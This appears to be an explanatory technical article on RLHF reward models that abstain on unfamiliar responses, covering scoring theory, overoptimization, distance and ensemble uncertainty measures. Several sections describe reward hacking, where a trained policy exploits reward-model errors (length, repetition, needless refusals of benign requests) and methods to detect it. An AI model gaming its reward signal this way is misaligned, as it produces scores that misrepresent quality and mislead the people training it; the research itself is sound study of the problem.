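# Reward models that abstain on unfamiliar inputs, and what policy optimization should do with the abstentions

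## How reward models steer training, and why they meet unfamiliar responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People read pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A developer then fits a second model, called the reward model, to those comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that stands in for human judgement. During training, it scores far more responses than people could read. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the theory treats it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

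A reward model returns a number for any text. If the response is in a language or style absent from the model's training comparisons, nothing about the number shows that it is a guess. One remedy is to let the evaluator abstain. Here, "evaluator" means anything that scores responses in training: a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or an automatic checker. An abstention leaves the training algorithm with an unscored response, and the sensible ways to handle it depend on how the algorithm turns scores into changes in probability.

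### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit the scores, a developer usually adds a small output layer that produces a single number to a language model, then trains the whole model to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over the dataset, where y_c is the response the labeller chose and y_r the one the labeller rejected.

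This formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no preference probability, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The constant can also differ between prompts, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and show that equivalent functions yield identical preference probabilities. The data therefore determine scores only up to a separate constant for each prompt.

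The statistical literature makes the same point using a graph whose links are comparisons. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a constraint such as "the scores sum to zero" determines the scores uniquely only if the graph is connected. Preference data for language models contain no links between prompts. A neural network still returns a definite level for each prompt because it shares parameters across prompts, but fitting does not push that level toward the correct value. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

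So a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero across all prompts, but on a given prompt every response, good or bad, may still score above zero. Zero does have a meaning for some evaluators. For example, an outcome reward model, which is trained on labels of "correct" and "incorrect", returns the probability that a response is correct, so zero means certainly incorrect and one means certainly correct.

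### The objective and its optimum

Maximising the score alone would let the policy wander anywhere, so the standard objective charges for distance:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the policy itself writes. The KL coefficient β sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, as do Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*:

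π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody computes it, and training algorithms only approximate the solution.

Under the formula, the odds of one response against another equal their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. A gap of one point multiplies the odds by about 7 when β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A one-point error in the gap has the same effect as a real one-point advantage. The free constant doesn't change the optimum, because adding a function of the prompt to every score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

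Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL term partly as a way to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The term is an imprecise way to do this, because the penalty depends on how improbable a response is under the reference policy, and an improbable response can still be easy to judge. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as training has moved to reasoning problems with checkable answers, and that many such set-ups switch them off.

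### From scores to advantages

In practice, an algorithm samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and moves the parameters in the direction A · ∇ log π(y | x). Moving along the gradient makes response y more probable. The multiplier A, called the advantage, is the response's score minus a baseline for its prompt. The update makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. It can also cancel the free constant.

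Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a critic, an extra network that learns to predict the score from the prompt and the part of the response written so far. PPO also clips its updates, which limits their size but doesn't determine their direction. Once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio in the direction indicated by the advantage, the gradient for that token drops to zero.

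REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses no critic. It samples a group of G responses to one prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average score of the others. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that RLOO beat PPO on every dataset and model in its comparison. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common in reasoning training, subtracts the mean of the whole group from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.

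Take four responses to one prompt, with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6. The group mean is 3 and the standard deviation 1.87.

| Response | Score | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| B | 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| C | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 2.00 | +4.00 | +1.60 |

If PPO's critic predicted 2.5 for this prompt, the advantages would be −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +3.5 (treating each response as a single step). Adding ten to all four scores would not change any of the RLOO or GRPO advantages in the table.

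Now suppose that D is unlike anything in the reward model's training data and that a careful reader would have given it a 2. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 2, the RLOO advantages would be −1.33, 0, +1.33 and 0. The scoring error therefore made D the response that training reinforces most, and it removed all the reinforcement that C, the best of the four, should have received. Under PPO, the error affects other responses more slowly, because the critic's prediction for C does not depend on the other responses in the batch. The critic will still learn from the inflated score later.

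### Why training produces unfamiliar responses

The comparisons used to train a reward model usually come from the reference policy or something close to it, and every update then moves the policy away from that source. The optimum above gives extra weight to responses whose high scores outweigh their low reference probability, and those responses were rare when the labellers did their work. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) classes RLHF as offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record with no new trials. It notes that each round is still offline even when developers alternate training with fresh labelling. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), warns that the policy's shift away from the labelled data can leave scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit.

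Drift alone would produce errors in both directions, but optimization favors responses whose errors raise their scores. If a score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero, then the average true quality of responses with a given score is the score times Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)). In an invented example, quality has variance 1, and the error has variance 0.25 on familiar responses and 4 on unfamiliar ones. A score of 2 then implies an expected quality of 1.6 for a familiar response and 0.4 for an unfamiliar one. About 4% of familiar responses score above 2, compared with about 19% of unfamiliar ones. Even with no difference in average quality, unfamiliar responses are overrepresented among the top scores because their scores are less accurate. The effect requires only that errors grow with unfamiliarity.

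*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for this selection on noise and describes a second failure, in which the relation between score and quality breaks down outside the training data. In the paper's example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

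### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues also ran the classic experiment on training a policy against an imperfect reward model. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against the small models and used the gold model's score as the true score. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Overoptimization is this second stage of training, when true quality declines while the reward model's score is still rising.

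The gold score under reinforcement learning followed d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Under best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, it followed d(a − b·d). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a larger b brings the peak closer to the initial policy. Larger reward models had smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A KL penalty did not improve the best gold score achievable at a given d. It acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

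They attribute the fall mainly to responses leaving the reward model's training distribution. They did not measure how unfamiliar the responses were, but their indirect argument is decent. Selection on noise, in the simple form above, slows the growth of true quality but can never reverse it, so something else must cause the fall.

These were GPT-3 models, so the curves are mainly of historical interest, but their shape has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how far optimization can usefully go with a given amount of data. In theory, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of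 comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The useful budget K therefore grows with log M, and each additional unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

The log M limit arises because, in the model of Aouad and colleagues, a response that appears in no comparison has average expected quality, so choosing it gains nothing. This is too pessimistic, since the model treats responses as independent, whereas a real reward model generalises from one to another. Still, experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons agree with it quite well. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, against 80.3% for √M. Log M did almost as well (99.0%), so the results support slow growth more strongly than the exact square root. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled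 responses, and no policy was trained with reinforcement learning.

A policy can change during training without overoptimizing its reward model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against a language-model judge whose outputs had been calibrated as probabilities. An answer key, hidden from the judge, showed whether each of the 25,600 samples in a run was correct. The judge's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The run was short and used questions with definite answers, which is about as favorable a setting as possible.

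### How accuracy and confidence fail

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) studied a reward model without training a policy. They took an open reward model and a set of English texts with pairs of candidate summaries, and machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and the share of choices it gets right.

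| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did much more harm than unfamiliar prompts. This is unfortunate for reinforcement learning, because the policy changes the responses while the developer keeps the prompts fixed.

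To vary the distance from the training data, LeVine and colleagues then inserted, deleted or replaced random words at increasing rates. With mild corruption of the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With heavy corruption, confidence fell sharply too, and calibration was better than on clean text. Translation had about the same effect as a corruption rate of 15%. If this pattern carries over to policy training, calibration is worst just outside the training data, where a policy that moves in small steps goes first.

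Good calibration far from the training distribution means only that the reward model gives two garbled summaries nearly equal scores. Comparing translated summaries with each other does not test how the model scores an unfamiliar response relative to a familiar one, which matters because an RLOO or GRPO group can contain both.

Which responses are unfamiliar also depends on the reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which compute a score from the probabilities of a policy trained directly on comparisons. On mathematics pairs like those in training, both ranked about 97% correctly. When the surface wording shifted, the ordinary models ranked 98.8% correctly and the implicit ones 51.5%, close to chance. When the subject matter shifted, the implicit models did as well as the ordinary ones or better.

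### What an abstention is about

A reward model's low confidence can have two sources. Suppose a thousand labellers compare two poems and split evenly. Equal scores are then correct, and more labels would only confirm them. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real disagreement or noise in the labels. Now suppose the reward model gives equal scores to two proofs in a notation absent from its training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and can be reduced with more labels. The Bradley–Terry probability is 50% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own.

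Lou and colleagues try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Their reward model outputs a mean and a spread for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and the spread represents aleatoric uncertainty. They train three such models and take the disagreement among them as epistemic uncertainty. They concede that the two are usually hard to tell apart, and they filter out responses where either is high. The difference matters for abstention because declining to score the poems throws away a correct score, while declining to score the proofs withholds a score based on little evidence.

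An evaluator's abstention also differs from a policy's refusal to answer. The evaluator scores a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", like any other response, and training makes it more or less likely. When the evaluator abstains, the response has no score, but it may still be a complete and excellent answer.

The training algorithm needs a way to handle responses that have no trustworthy score. It samples G responses to a prompt, and the evaluator scores some and abstains on those it classes as unfamiliar, for example because they are far from its training data or because several reward models disagree about them. But the update multiplies every response's gradient by an advantage, and in RLOO and GRPO every advantage depends on the whole group's scores. The effect of filling in a zero therefore depends on where the reward model's other scores happen to lie. If D in the group above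 is unscored and gets a zero, its RLOO advantage is −2. A second reward model could rank every pair of responses the same way but give scores ten points lower for this prompt, and the same zero would then have an advantage of +8. The developer could instead choose another fixed value, leave the response out of the update, attach a penalty or a bonus, constrain the policy around it, or ask a person for a label. These choices push the policy in different directions on behaviour that nobody has judged.

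## Measuring unfamiliarity by distance from the training data

To abstain on unfamiliar responses, an evaluator must measure how unfamiliar each one is. The easiest source for this measurement is the reward model's internal representation. A reward model passes a prompt and response through many layers, and the last one before the output layer produces a vector z, usually a few thousand numbers long. The output layer computes the score as wᵀz, a weighted sum of those numbers. A developer can run the training data through the model, store a summary of the resulting vectors, and measure how far a new response's z is from them.

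*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) applied this idea to RLHF. It uses the last layer on the grounds that z carries rich general information, whereas the weights w come only from the preference data and are poorly determined where those data are sparse. The measurement takes little extra computation because training already computes z to get the score.

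### Four measures

**Mahalanobis distance** summarises the training vectors by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean of the training data in standard deviations. If the training vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 2 along another, a point 4 units from the mean is 0.4 standard deviations away if it lies along the first axis and 2 if it lies along the second. With an image classifier, developers usually compute a mean for each class and take the smallest distance. A reward model has no classes, so they compute a single mean. If the training data form separate clusters, such as code and poetry, that mean can fall in the empty space between them, and a response near it would have a distance near zero despite being unlike anything in the data.

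The inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ is also unstable in some networks, because nearly all the variation in z lies along one direction. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) handles this by rescaling every vector to unit length and adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) also rescales the vectors, but because their lengths vary much more than a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance would predict, which degrades detection. Both papers study classifiers. In a reward model, rescaling has a drawback, because tripling the length of z triples wᵀz. A response that scores highly because its z is unusually long would look ordinary after rescaling.

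**Nearest-neighbour distance** needs no mean or covariance. The developer stores all the training vectors and computes

d_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. This copes with separate clusters, at the price of a large store and a search for every response. It is also sensitive to strays. With k = 1, a single odd training example makes everything near it look familiar. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) improves detection by pulling such extreme vectors toward the centre.

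**A Bayesian linear head** measures how uncertain the score is, which is closer to what abstention needs. It replaces the single weight vector w with a distribution over the weight vectors that fit the comparisons. Before seeing data, each weight has mean zero and variance 1/λ. After training, a Gaussian approximation gives the weights a covariance of H⁻¹, and the standard deviation of the score is u:

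H = λI + ∑ᵢ cᵢ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)ᵀ, u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

Here zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison i. The factor cᵢ is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability, so comparisons with p near 1/2 get the most weight. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets every cᵢ to 1 so that updating H takes little compute. In its comparison of methods, this head worked much better on a network already tuned for reward modelling.

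Suppose z has two coordinates and λ = 1. In 99 training comparisons the two responses differ by one unit along the first axis, and in 3 they differ by one unit along the second. Then H = diag(100, 4), and

u(1, 0) = √(1/100) = 0.1, u(0, 1) = √(1/4) = 0.5.

Having 33 times as many comparisons reduces the score's uncertainty by a factor of five. Uncertainty is also proportional to the length of z, so u(5, 0) is 0.5 as well.

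H is built only from differences between paired responses, so any coordinate with the same value in both responses cancels. Suppose one coordinate records whether the prompt is about medicine. Even if the training set has thousands of medical comparisons, that coordinate's entry in H stays at λ, and every medical response gets a large u. The large u is correct for the raw score, because comparisons don't determine the constant added to every score for a prompt. But that constant doesn't affect training when the baseline removes it.

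*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore gives a formula for the uncertainty of the advantage. With z̄ as the average vector of the group, the advantage of response j is wᵀ(zⱼ − z̄), and its standard deviation is √((zⱼ − z̄)ᵀ H⁻¹ (zⱼ − z̄)). This can be much smaller than the uncertainty of the raw scores. For example, with H as above, two responses to one prompt at (1, 1) and (0, 1) have raw scores with uncertainties of 0.51 and 0.50, but the gap between the scores, which is the RLOO advantage in a group of two, has an uncertainty of only 0.1. A developer who abstained whenever u exceeded 0.4 would discard both scores, even though the data support the comparison between them well.

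**The spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP)** deals with two weaknesses of the linear head. One is that u depends only on the direction and length of z, so a point in a gap between clusters can get a small u. The other is that the network may map very different texts to nearly the same z, which defeats any distance. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP for classifiers. It swaps the output layer for an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training points. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes the variance compactly:

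φ(z) = cos(Wz + b), variance(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹ φ(z).

W and b are fixed random numbers, and the rows of Ψ are the φ vectors of the training examples. The formula is the same as the linear head's, with φ(z) in place of z. Two φ vectors are similar only if the underlying points are close, so a point in a gap in the training data gets a high variance. A reward model learns from comparisons, so the rows of Ψ would naturally be the differences φ(z⁺) − φ(z⁻).

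SNGP's other component limits the weights of the hidden layers. Let m be the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix V can stretch a vector. In the version that *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) describes, training rescales V to cV/m after any update that leaves m above a chosen limit c. Many networks, including transformers, have layers that add a correction to their input. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most c < 1, two inputs end up between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times as far apart as they were, so the layer cannot merge them. The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.1, it ensures only that thirty layers preserve at least 4% of the original distance.

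According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP matches an ensemble of several networks in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, while using little more computation than a single network. This makes it practical for deciding whether to send each response to a stronger judge. It doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from the possibility that training could have produced a quite different network.

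### Reward hacking as an outlier

The most extensive test of distance in RLHF concerns reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each prompt and response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. An encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, the model draws a sample, and a small network turns the sample into a score. Training adds a penalty to the usual comparison loss when the encoder's output departs from a standard Gaussian. The penalty discourages the encoder from carrying information, so it tends to keep only what helps predict preferences.

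Miao and colleagues fine-tuned each of four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on example conversations, fitted reward models to Anthropic's public comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained policies with PPO. They used GPT-4 to label the policies' responses as hacked if they were severely repetitive, refused a benign request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. They also computed each response's Mahalanobis distance in InfoRM's compressed space, using prompts from 15 datasets.

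For all four models and all 15 datasets, the hacked responses lay much farther out than the trained policies' normal responses, which stayed close to the starting model's. Miao and colleagues report histograms rather than error rates, so it is hard to tell how many hacked responses a given cut-off would miss. They also tried other distances in the same space, using Llama2-7B. The groups overlapped heavily with Euclidean distance, and nearly all responses were close to zero with cosine distance.

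In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had also found only a weak link in ordinary reward models. It used a cruder index, which grouped the policy's responses into clusters and measured the distance from the centre of each cluster to the nearest response of the starting model. So the best evidence for using distance comes from a reward model designed for compression, and a developer who adds a Mahalanobis distance to an existing reward model shouldn't expect the same result.

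Some of the separation may also come from the processing. Miao and colleagues first apply a mapping that preserves local structure and, by their account, makes hacked responses easier to distinguish. They also drop reference responses outside a high-probability ellipsoid so that the rest look more Gaussian. This shrinks Σ, which increases D² for every other response. They then compare D² with a chi-squared distribution and flag a response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time. In 128 dimensions, the typical D² is 128 and the 1% cut-off is about 168, so a response only 15% farther from the mean than a typical one can be flagged. Because this margin is small, modest departures from a Gaussian shape could greatly change the number of false alarms.

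The study also relies on GPT-4's labels. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detectors, shows how much the choice of labeller can matter. It measures AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The three best language models reached 0.96, while the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, reached 0.82 and flagged 35% of the benign responses. The labelling criteria are probably a bigger problem. They cover repetition, needless refusal and irrelevance, which affect a whole response and are easy to see, so a fluent answer built on an invented fact would have counted as normal. The study is good evidence that distance can detect crude failures, but it provides little evidence about subtle ones.

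The researchers also used the distance in training by subtracting γD(z) from the score, where γ sets the strength of the penalty (0.1 worked best). GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with two alternatives, InfoRM with no penalty and InfoRM with the usual KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the distance-penalised policy won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Policy | No penalty, helpfulness prompts | No penalty, harmlessness prompts | KL penalty, helpfulness prompts | KL penalty, harmlessness prompts |
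|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |

Compared with no penalty, the gains are mostly on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still suffered some hacking. In a separate test where these prompts made up a smaller share of training, the margin on them narrowed to 28.5% wins and 19.8% losses. This is expected if the penalty works by preventing hacking. Compared with the KL penalty, the advantage is largest on the helpfulness prompts. A plausible reason is that rewording an answer can make it very improbable under the starting model while barely moving its compressed vector, so the distance penalty restricts the policy less.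 GPT-4 was both the judge here and the labeller, so the two sets of results are not independent.

Miao and colleagues also trained a policy against an ordinary reward model and used the share of outliers in InfoRM's space to decide when to stop training. The policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty. For abstention, this means that the model that measures unfamiliarity can be different from the one that gives the score.

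### Familiar to which model?

InfoRM computes μ and Σ from the starting model's responses, not from the comparisons that trained the reward model. Its distance therefore measures how far the policy has moved, much as a KL penalty does, and this can differ from how far a response lies from the reward model's training data. If the comparisons included plenty of French but the starting model never writes it, a French answer would get a large distance even though the reward model can judge it. Conversely, a table would get a small distance if the starting model often uses tables, even if the comparisons contained none and the table's score is a guess. This second error is worse for abstention because the reward model would keep scoring tables throughout training instead of abstaining.

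Miao and colleagues do offer an argument that the two kinds of distance agree. They assume that the true score is linear in z and that the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the fitted ones. The lowest score consistent with the ellipsoid is then the fitted score minus a multiple of √(zᵀS⁻¹z), where S is the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over the comparisons. This is the linear head's uncertainty without the λ term. To get from S to the starting model's responses, they assume that both responses in every comparison are independent draws from the starting model, with an average z of zero. S is then about twice the corresponding sum for the starting model's responses, and the two distances are proportional. (The actual penalty measures from the mean μ, a change they make afterwards to capture departures from the starting model better.)

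Neither half of that assumption fits the experiments. Other models wrote the responses in Anthropic's comparisons, and two responses to the same prompt are not independent, because they share the part of z that depends on the prompt. Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 10 across responses, of which 9 comes from the prompt and 1 from the response. If the responses were independent, the average squared difference within a pair would be 20. Because they share a prompt, its contribution cancels and the average is 2. The starting model's covariance therefore overstates the evidence about that coordinate tenfold and understates the uncertainty by a factor of about three.

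The remedy is to compute μ and Σ, or better, H, from the comparisons the reward model was trained on, but someone using a downloaded reward model may not have that data.

### What distance misses

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the broadest recent critique of these methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a network trained to separate certain categories need not learn features that don't help separate them, so an entirely new input can have the same features as familiar ones. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats.

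A reward model can have the same blind spot. If labellers never checked citations, the comparisons don't reward the model for distinguishing real citations from invented ones. If both produce the same z, no formula applied to z can tell them apart. Pretraining the underlying language model on enormous amounts of text can help, because z may then encode far more than the comparisons require. Li and colleagues agree that larger models with broader pretraining do better. But they also trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test.

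Actual detectors did considerably worse than that classifier, largely because a distance adds up differences along every direction, including many irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that improved detection on one collection of images worsened it on others. Detection also improved steadily as Li and colleagues gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. With InfoRM, Mahalanobis distance worked better than Euclidean distance. The best distance seems to depend on the representation and on the kind of novelty, and a developer can't know the kind of novelty in advance.

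SNGP tries to keep different inputs apart, while InfoRM deliberately discards information that doesn't predict preferences. Discarding it helped InfoRM rank pairs from the RewardBench test set more accurately than an ordinary reward model, by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points across all four language models. But a feature that was irrelevant in the training comparisons may be the one that distinguishes a new response from the training data.

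More data doesn't necessarily help either. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian last layer to growing numbers of images and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. The two-dimensional example shows why. With a hundred times as many comparisons of the same two kinds, H becomes diag(9901, 301), and the uncertainties fall from 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.01 and 0.06. A new kind of response whose z lies along those axes also gets the lower uncertainties. The extra confidence is justified only if the same weighted sum of z is right for the new kind of response, and comparisons of the old kinds cannot test that.

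Even a perfect measure of novelty would not separate good behaviour from bad. *DistAL* (2026), a method for training robots, uses the negative of a nearest-neighbour distance as a reward at every time step. This distance predicted failure better than the other detection methods in the paper's comparison, but the paper describes two weaknesses. A robot recovering from a mistake may have to pass through unfamiliar states, and a policy could collect reward by staying in familiar ones. To keep the reward tied to success, *DistAL* retains a large penalty for actual failure. The problem is worse for a language model whose developer wants answers better than any in the training data, because an original proof and a page of gibberish can be equally far from that data.

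Exploits can be close to the training data, as with the overvalued length in the example of Gao and colleagues. Suppose the first axis in the worked example is length and each unit adds one point. A response five units longer than another gains five points with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gain looks very certain. The comparisons do establish the effect of length over the range they cover. The error comes from extending that effect in a straight line beyond the range, and u is calculated as if this extension were correct.

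There is weak experimental evidence of exploits near familiar data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on comparisons, holding each more tightly to the reference policy than the last. They then trained each version further against the average of three reward models, using school mathematics problems with known answers. The most tightly held version wrote the responses closest to the centre of the reward models' training data and also had the most reward hacking, scoring 145.8 on their cumulative measure against 43.0 and 31.1 for the others. But three results fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, and the measure is unreliable. It is based on the reward minus true accuracy, each divided by its starting value. For most of training this gap was negative, which on the paper's own definition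 is the opposite of hacking, and in one version it fell as low as −3 million.

An alternative to distance is to train a detector on known exploits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one model searches for responses that fool a fixed reward model, and another learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations. The detector then suppresses the reward for suspicious responses during training. It can catch an exploit that lies close to familiar data if the representations distinguish it, but it is weak against exploits unlike those in its training set. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with images, training a classifier on keyboards, porcupines, and an "other" category made up of cups and skyscrapers. The classifier put bottles and cans in "other", but it failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines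 more than cups or skyscrapers.

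## Measuring unfamiliarity by disagreement between reward models

A developer can also train several reward models on the same comparisons and check whether they agree about a response. The members of such an ensemble differ in their random seeds, in the samples of comparisons they learn from, or in the language models they start from. Where the comparisons determine a score, the members should end up close together. Elsewhere, each can guess differently. With K members, the usual summary is the mean score r̄ and the standard deviation u:

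u(x, y) = √(∑ₖ (rₖ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1)).

Suppose five reward models in an ensemble score one response 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another 4, 0, 3, −1 and 4. Both responses have a mean score of 2, but the standard deviations are 0.07 and 2.35. A single reward model might have scored both responses 2.

The spread mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, because members that learn from evenly split labels should all arrive at equal scores.

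Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models that agree on familiar data also agree on unfamiliar data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% if they didn't. Some of those disagreements were probably near-ties. Stronger evidence is that the models' rankings diverged further as reinforcement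 learning changed the policy, especially when the KL coefficient was low.

### What the members share

Full copies of a reward model are expensive, so most ensembles save money by sharing part of the network or its training.

| Members | What differs between them | What the developer stores | Work to score a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies, pretrained separately | Everything | K models | K full passes |
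| Full copies of one pretrained model | Changes made in fine-tuning | K models | K full passes |
| Low-rank adapters | Small corrections throughout the network | One model and K adapters | K full passes |
| Separate heads | The output layers | One model and K heads | One pass and K heads |
| Dropout before the last layer | Which features are switched off | One model | One pass and K last layers |

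A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. This saves memory, but every adapter changes the hidden layers, so each one needs its own pass through the network. Heads avoid the extra passes because they all take the same vector z as input. But if two responses have the same z, each head gives them the same score. Dropout shares the most, since it trains one network with features randomly switched off, then scores each response several times with different features off.

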